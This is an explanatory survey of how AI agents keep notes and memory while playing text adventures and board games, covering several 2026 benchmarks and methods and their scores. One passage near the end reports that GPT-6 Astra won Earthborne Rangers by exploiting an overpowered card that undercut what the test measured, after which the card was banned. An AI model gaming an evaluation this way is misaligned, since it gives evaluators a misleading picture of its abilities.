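*[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, a post by the blogger derekjames, describes an unpublished game he wrote, which therefore has no walkthrough. The game has ten rooms, three keys and a final door with three locks. In its central puzzle, a crank turns a room two rooms away, and passages open only when the openings line up. The player has to turn the crank, walk back and notice that a new exit has appeared. This requires comparing the current text with an earlier one, so the puzzle tests memory as well as reasoning.

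For several months in 2026, no model finished the game. Claude Fable 5 worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but got only part of the way through the game. Claude Opus 5 then solved everything in 76 turns, compared with the 48 a perfect player would need. It had two wrong theories about the crank before it noticed that the north passage had opened. It also put down a lantern it needed for another puzzle and nearly left it behind before going back for it.

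These detours make a memorized solution unlikely. The blogger also checked that no hints had leaked to the model from other parts of his program. But his earlier posts had described some of the puzzles. *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, for instance, explains that the crank rotates a chamber and opens or closes passages. Each post about the game makes it a weaker control against memorization. The agent also kept a map and a list of hypotheses, so the result doesn't show what it could achieve by reading the transcript alone.

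Other researchers build new text worlds for the same reason. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) generates games automatically. In one of them, GPT-5 earned a main-quest reward of 3 with a long context alone and 2 when it also wrote reflections or summaries. A one-point difference in one game is weak evidence for either approach. CrucibleBench has a 12-room world whose characters remember how the player has treated them, and its public data include 650 runs by 13 models.

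Most of these new games are much shorter than the old ones. A run in CrucibleBench lasts at most 50 turns, and Claude Opus 5 needed 76 turns in the ten-room game, while a TextQuests run can last 500. The longest transcripts therefore come from the games whose solutions are most widely available, and models rarely have to recall something from hundreds of steps back in a game whose solution is unknown. NetHack is an exception because its levels are random and its games are very long, but the agent that won it did not rely on a single transcript.

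The blog Entropic Thoughts tests models on lesser-known games, using a prompt that its author keeps secret so that models can't train on it. Five of the nine games are recent competition entries, including one he wrote himself. At each turn the model receives the game's latest output, its own reasoning from the previous turn, and questions about its goals and unsolved puzzles, but not the full transcript. The author reports that most models otherwise fixate on some unimportant detail and stop making progress. To remember where it left a lantern, the model must write the location down again every turn.

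## Written notes and memory between attempts

If an agent writes down that it left the lantern on the grass, the note stays useful until the game ends. When the game restarts, the lantern is back on the trophy case and the note is wrong. "Memory" in work on text games therefore means both knowing which hidden state the agent is in during the current episode and knowing what it learned about the game from earlier episodes.

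| What the agent writes down | For the rest of this game | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| The lantern is on the grass behind the house | Needed, until something moves the lantern | False |
| The lantern starts on the trophy case | No longer helps | True, and saves a search |
| Going into the cellar without a light is usually fatal | True | True |

DRRN does only the second job. Its weights store what it learned over thousands of episodes, but it doesn't retain each text once the next one arrives. A language model with fixed weights has to do both jobs through written notes, and it can confuse the two kinds. If it carries the first note in the table into a new game, it will go east from the Kitchen to get a lantern that is in the Living Room to the west.

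### Keeping less than everything

During a single game, the simplest record is the full transcript. TextQuests did not test a shorter record against it, but Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* makes that comparison in another kind of game. Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, and the models play it through text several times in a row, for up to 21 objectives each time. When the conversation reaches a set length, the software replaces it with a summary. After that, the model keeps specific facts only if it has written them in its notes.

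Epoch AI ran five models with this limit set at 250,000 tokens and again at about 90% of each model's context window. With the shorter limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 gained 3 to 4 points, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A model that does worse with a longer record has more to gain from good notes.

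### AutoMem and the cluttered map

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOMEM*, treat note-taking as a skill that an agent can improve separately from its play. Their agent has a folder of text files, and at every step it goes through two routines:

1. In the log routine, it looks at the game's reply to its last action and decides whether to record anything. It can add to a file, start a new one or rewrite an entry.
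2. In the plan routine, it decides what it needs to know, searches or reads the files, and then chooses its next action.

The tests used three games that build a new world for every episode: the survival game Crafter, the short dungeon tasks of MiniHack, and the full game of NetHack. A map from an earlier episode is useless in these games, so the files mainly serve the first purpose.

Qwen2.5-32B, the language model that played the games, was not good at keeping files, and Wu and colleagues improved its note-taking in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6 read complete logs of Qwen's games, looked for places where poor notes had caused trouble, and rewrote the program around the model, including its prompts and file layout. In NetHack, for example, the agent kept adding coordinates to a map file until thousands of duplicates buried the useful entries, so Claude changed the format to allow only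 one entry per coordinate. Wu and colleagues kept a revision only if the agent then progressed further on the same set of worlds.

In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.7 picked out the model's own best decisions about notes, and Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. The copy then handled the files, while the original model still chose the moves. The table gives the average progress through each game, with Gemini 3 Pro, which played without AutoMem, for comparison:

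| Agent | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with the last 16 steps only | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| With files, before any improvement | 25.0% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| After Claude's revisions | 47.3% | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| After fine-tuning the note-keeper as well | 51.4% | 30.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 40.0% | 6.8% |

Having files made little difference at first. On MiniHack, the model reached 10% with no files and a prompt to reason before each move, slightly better than with files. Most of the improvement came from Claude's revisions. The gain from fine-tuning was smaller than the statistical uncertainty in all three games.

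Claude could change any part of the program, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions for playing. Wu and colleagues argue that the agent plays better because its notes are better, since an agent with a good map wastes fewer moves on places it has already explored. They don't report a version in which Claude improved only the playing instructions, which would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of the notes. The reported scores also come from a fixed list of ten worlds. If Claude's revisions had to pass a test on those same worlds, the scores are somewhat too high.

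The revisions are a kind of memory between attempts. Claude read about earlier episodes and recorded a better way of keeping a map. This method is still useful even when the map is not.

### A scratchpad and a plain conversation

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model its history in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors. The Basic setup sends the model the game's instructions and the conversation so far. Guided Memory sends it a compact record of plans, landmarks and recent actions, which the model updates in separate calls, along with advice for the current floor.

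Three versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol, played five episodes per setting. With reasoning effort set to high, Guided Memory helped Terra and slightly helped Sol, but Luna did better with the plain conversation. The difference for Sol grew when it could reason for longer. Its score levelled off near 11% of the maximum reward with the plain conversation, but reached 15.8% with Guided Memory at the highest effort. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in a single trial episode with Guided Memory, but it didn't play with the plain conversation, so it's unclear how much the notes contributed to that score.

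Sol's gain may not come from the notes either. Guided Memory also provides advice for each floor, of the kind a player would otherwise learn from earlier attempts, and makes extra model calls. A plain conversation with the same floor advice would have been a fairer comparison.

How the game presented its current state mattered more than either kind of memory, because good notes can't make up for an observation that the model misreads. With Guided Memory and high effort, Sol scored 11.4% when it saw the surroundings as a grid of text symbols, 3.7% when it saw an image, and 0.3% when it read Craftax's original text description.

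The GPT-6 Astra agent that won NetHack while keeping its memory in files got much further than any result in the AutoMem table. But Astra is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-32B, and one win doesn't show how it would have done with a different kind of memory.

### Keeping a list of theories

The agent that finished the ten-room adventure with Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 kept a map, a list of theories about the game and a diagram of what causes what, in addition to a record of events. Before each command, it had to consider which action would be most informative about its current theories. Afterwards, it could confirm, revise or discard them.

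The rotating room puzzle shows how this helped. The agent first thought the crank turned the entrance hall, but dropped the theory when it went to look and found nothing changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock in another room, and noted that the walk there "also re-checks whether the north arch changed." The lock hadn't moved, but on its way back the agent saw that the north passage was open and corrected its diagram of how the crank worked.

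The written theories gave the agent something definite to check, and the note reminded it to compare the arch with what it had seen before. But it found the answer while testing a wrong theory, so luck played a part. Even with the list, the agent spent seven failed turns with a magnifying glass and formed three more wrong theories during them.

It is unclear how much the notes contributed to the win. The game's author had added these tools over about four months, and earlier models using versions of the same program often got stuck repeating themselves. He also adjusted the program the night before Opus 5 won, so the win could be due to the new model, the adjustment or both. He published no run of Opus 5 without the notes.

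### Returning to a promising position

The second job is easier to study because an experimenter can let an agent play the same game many times and see whether it improves. XTX, the 2022 agent that averaged 56% on twelve Jericho games, is a good example from before language models became the main approach. Its name is short for "eXploit-Then-eXplore", and it builds on Go-Explore, the method Madotto and colleagues used for cooking games.

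The idea is to get back to a good position before trying anything new. Suppose the route to the troll takes 50 commands and an agent experiments on one turn in twenty. It completes the route without a detour in only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its episodes. If it repeats the known route and experiments only afterwards, nearly all of its experiments take place near the troll, where it still has something to learn.

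XTX learns to imitate its most promising past runs so that it can return to the positions they reached. From there, a Q-learning network chooses its actions, with an extra reward for curiosity. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) reports that XTX scored 103.4 on Zork I after 800,000 steps of play, about twice DRRN-LoG's score.

Kim and Hwang's own agent, GLoW, applies the same idea with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and only 1,000 steps. It works in rounds:

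1. It keeps the five runs with the highest scores so far, as complete sequences of texts and commands.
2. The model reads them and picks out important positions. For each one it notes the score that the runs achieved from there and estimates how much more might be possible.
3. Using these notes, the model chooses a position from an archive of everything the agent has reached, and the agent replays the commands that lead there.
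4. It plays on from that position up to three times, for at most 50 steps each.
5. After each attempt, the model compares the attempts and writes down which choices made the difference, and why.

The estimate in step 2 matters when several good runs end in the same place. If they all die at the troll, they score few points from there, but the model may still give the position a high estimate because much of the game lies beyond it.

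Step 5 is loosely based on a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of position s, so the advantage is how much better action a is than what the agent can usually expect there. Suppose the agent continues from the Living Room three times. It ends with 35 points in each of the two attempts without the sword and 50 in the one with it. The average is 40, so taking the sword looks 10 points better than usual, even though the command earns no points immediately. In GLoW, the model writes its conclusions in words instead of calculating these numbers, so it can include a reason, such as that the troll blocks the way.

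### What the language models carried over

Kim and Hwang compared GLoW with four other designs that used the same model, the same number of steps and the same list of valid actions. ReAct, which reasons in writing before each command, starts every episode from nothing. Reflexion also writes a reflection after each episode and reads up to ten of them before the next. ICRL (in-context reinforcement learning) reads the complete record of its last ten episodes. IGE (Intelligent Go-Explore) lets the model choose a position to return to, but without GLoW's analysis. The scores are the highest each agent reached, averaged over three runs:

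| Agent | What it carries between episodes | Zork I | Deephome | Detective | Ludicorp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing | 48.3 | 11.0 | 113.3 | 19.7 |
| Reflexion | Its reflections | 48.0 | 22.0 | 166.7 | 21.7 |
| ICRL | Records of its last ten episodes | 51.7 | 24.0 | 233.3 | 32.0 |
| IGE | Positions to return to | 44.3 | 71.3 | 316.7 | 28.3 |
| GLoW | Positions, its best runs and written comparisons | 73.0 | 75.0 | 310.0 | 73.7 |

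On Zork I, reflecting on earlier attempts made no difference, and reading the full records made very little. Both helped on *Detective*.

IGE's large gains on *Deephome* and *Detective* probably have a simpler cause. IGE and GLoW can return to a position they reached earlier and continue from there, while ReAct, Reflexion and ICRL start each 50-step episode at the beginning of the game and never get past step 50. Judging by how Kim and Hwang divide up the 1,000 steps, the replayed commands don't count towards the total. GLoW hardly improves on IGE in these two games, so returning to a good position seems to account for nearly all of the gain.

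Kim and Hwang removed parts of GLoW to see what each contributed on *Zork I* and *Ludicorp*, where returning to earlier states wasn't enough. On *Zork I*, the score fell from 73.0 to 61.7 without the five best runs, but only to 70.0 when the agent reflected on its latest attempt instead of comparing several. The comparisons mattered more on *Ludicorp*, where removing them lowered the score by 19 points. These scores are averages of three runs that often differed widely, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain.

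XTX's 103.4 and GLoW's 73.0 also aren't directly comparable. XTX played 800 times as many steps, while GLoW started with everything GPT-4.1 mini had learned from its training text, perhaps including parts of a walkthrough. GLoW's score is also the highest it reached at any point. By that measure, the DRRN that Yao and colleagues trained on Zork I reached 53, higher than ReAct's 48.3. Kim and Hwang list DRRN's average score, 32.6, beside their own best scores, which makes the language models look better than they would if all the scores were measured the same way.

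### Repeating a good run

An agent can find a good route and then fail to follow it again. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*, therefore judged each method only by its average score over the last four episodes. They compared six methods, all using the model Gemma 4 31B with fixed weights, on five Jericho games.

One of them, EvoTest, changes the agent's instructions, stored memories, settings and tool use between episodes. Another, JitRL, stores how well each action turned out and makes the model more likely to choose actions that led to high scores. Sun and colleagues point out a weakness of such records. If an agent gets into the kitchen and the cellar in every episode, the commands that earn those 35 points keep getting credit, and the agent keeps choosing them without learning what to do next.

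Their own method, EARN, gives less credit for reaching a score that the agent has already reached several times. When a sequence of L commands leads to a new high score, the i-th command receives

credit = (1 − i/L) × ρ + i/L

where ρ is a small starting credit. With ρ = 0.2 and four commands, the credits are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For a score that the agent reaches regularly, the credits instead rise from near zero to a lower maximum.

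EARN then adjusts the probability the model gives each candidate command. It multiplies each probability by e^(βA), where A is the command's credit relative to the other candidates and β sets the strength of the adjustment, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "open trap door" a probability of 0.6 and "take sword" 0.4, but "take sword" has worked better in the past. If A is −1 for "open trap door" and +1 for "take sword", and β is 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, so "take sword" is now the more likely command.

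In the last four episodes, EARN stops experimenting and replays its best stored route. Before each command, it checks that the situation matches the one it recorded and that the command is still available. If either check fails, it goes back to choosing commands with the model for the rest of the episode.

The table sets out the conditions behind the Zork I scores of XTX, GLoW and EARN. The three scores in the last column come from sessions of 30 episodes of 30 steps, 50 of 50, and 70 of 70. (The paper's description of the setup lists *Zork II*, but its results are labelled *Zork I*.)

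| | XTX | GLoW experiment | EARN experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Networks trained on the game | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
| Total steps | 800,000 | 1,000 | At most 900, 2,500 or 4,900 |
| Valid actions | Chooses from the list | Sees the list but may type other commands | Available actions are part of the input |
| Score | 103.4 | Best reached, mean of three runs | Average of the last four episodes |
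| Zork I: Reflexion | – | 48.0 | 2.5 / 2.5 / 5.0 |
| Zork I: records of earlier episodes | – | 51.7 | 5.0 / 41.3 / 5.0 |
| Zork I: EvoTest | – | – | 40.0 / 41.0 / 42.0 |
| Zork I: JitRL | – | – | 42.3 / 47.5 / 41.0 |
| Zork I: the new method | – | 73.0 | 47.5 / 54.0 / 59.0 |

Reflexion scores 48.0 in one experiment and 5.0 or less in the other. Its design is much the same in both, so the model, the prompts and the way scores are counted must explain most of the difference. Scores are comparable only within a column, where EARN clearly outscores EvoTest at every session length.

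But counting only four episodes favours EARN, because it replays its best route in exactly those four and the other methods have no replay mode. When Sun and colleagues turned replay off in the shortest sessions, EARN scored 12.0 on *Ztuu* instead of 20.8, and 3.0 on *Zork III* instead of 4.0. Its lead over JitRL shrank by about 60% on *Ztuu* and two-thirds on *Zork III*. EARN still beat every other method, so its credit assignment seems to help too.

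However, replay solves the problem of agents failing to repeat their best scores. In the sessions of 50 episodes, EARN matched its own best score in all of the last four episodes on every game. EvoTest did so 55% of the time and JitRL 5%. This measure doesn't reflect how good the best score was. In the longest Zork I session, the agent that read records of earlier episodes also matched its best every time, but that best was only 5 points.

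That agent had averaged 41.3 points in the middle-length session. Its fall to 5 with more practice suggests that results vary a lot between sessions, or that an early mistake in the records can trap an agent permanently.

A stored route is of little use if the task changes. Sun and colleagues also tested the methods on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments in which the objects and materials differ between episodes. EARN scored highest or tied for highest in 14 of 15 settings, but more practice didn't reliably improve its scores. On a task about electrical conductivity, its average fell from 87.3 after 10 episodes to 75.0 after 30, and on a version with unknown substances it fell from 82.0 to 60.5, barely above JitRL's 60.0.

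### Practice at an unfamiliar game

Epoch AI tested models on the board game Earthborne Rangers because it is obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorized it. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. The models had 10 or 30 playthroughs and knew that only the last fifth of these would count. The instructions encouraged them to take notes. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player completed.

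Part of the trouble was that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept making the same basic mistake of losing too many cards to "fatigue". The player's deck also serves as a health bar, and each point of fatigue removes a card. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way and can play about 15 rounds a day, while the two models lost 2.1 cards per round and played fewer than 8 rounds a day. They also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although they had plenty of practice games in which to try more, so they couldn't take notes on how most of them worked.

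Better notes would have helped only a little at the time. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice, they gained 2 to 3.5 objectives, still well short of the expert. The models were therefore poor both at writing useful notes and at acting on them. (A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.)

An outside audit that July found that the agents left contradictions in their notes uncorrected and filled their files with anecdotes about particular games instead of long-term strategies. In recording these anecdotes, the agents confused the two jobs of memory, since what happened in one playthrough is mostly irrelevant to the next. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether the agents would do so by themselves.

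To measure learning more directly, Epoch AI compared runs of ten playthroughs with runs of only two, in which the model had to aim for a high score immediately. Both counted the better of the last two playthroughs. At the time of the audit, the extra practice either made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch AI also saw more capable models take better notes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because the automatic summaries of earlier play can also carry lessons forward.

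High scores don't always come from this kind of gradual learning. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players avoid the fatigue and travel problems that the test is meant to pose.

The newest results overturn the finding from July. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Human learning is measured less exactly. Each person can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI measured learning as the difference between a player's first two playthroughs and last two. The players knew that the first two wouldn't count, which may have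 made their improvement look larger than it was.
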